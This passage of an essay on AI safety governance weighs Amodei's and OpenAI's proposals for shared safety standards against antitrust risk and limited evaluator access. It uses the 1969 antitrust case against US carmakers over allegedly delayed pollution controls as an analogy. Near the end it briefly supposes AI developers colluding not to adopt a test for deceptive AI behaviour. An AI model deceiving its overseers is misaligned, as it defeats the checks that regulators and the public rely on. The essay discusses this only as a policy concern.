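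Amodei and OpenAI propose different ways around this obstacle. Amodei wants a law that would let an agency block the training or release of any model that lacks adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers are not at "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check compliance. If the companies set the thresholds themselves and agreed not to cross them, they would be agreeing on the pace of development, and competition law is strictest about agreements of that kind.

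Even a rule that everyone accepts needs inspectors with enough access to check compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi reports that they have not fully granted it, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions, so a legal duty to publish a risk report may do little to change how a company acts.

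### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

Cooperation between competitors can also hold back research that protects the public. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing air pollution control equipment.

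The companies researched smog together and, from 1955, shared their pollution patents free of charge. But the government alleged that they had also agreed to introduce the equipment only at the same time. One device returned escaping engine gases to be burned. According to the government, the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models.

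Buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, but the carmakers still needed an agreement to avoid supplying it, because one company's success would have shown regulators what was possible. Suppose a device costs one carmaker $20 a car and its rivals $30. If that carmaker fits the device first and the state then requires it on every car, the carmaker gains a cost advantage of $10 a car. An agreement to move together removes the incentive to go first, and it saves the whole industry money. At 8 million cars a year, each year of delay would save at least $160 million.

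The delay in California ended after the state approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, which allowed it to require such equipment on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own designs. They settled the federal case in 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from such agreements and required them to license their pollution patents to others free of charge.

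The case is an imperfect comparison, because the carmakers allegedly delayed protective equipment, while Amodei wants to delay more capable models so that protective work has time to catch up. Scott and Scott also found that companies spent more on research to cut toxic emissions when they worked in joint ventures, so cooperation does not always weaken such research. But developers that set safety standards together could be tempted to delay protective measures, as the carmakers allegedly did. If one developer perfected a test for deceptive behaviour, regulators might require all of them to use it, so the others would gain by agreeing that nobody should adopt it early. A standard can guard against this by setting only a minimum and letting each developer adopt and publish something better without asking the rest.
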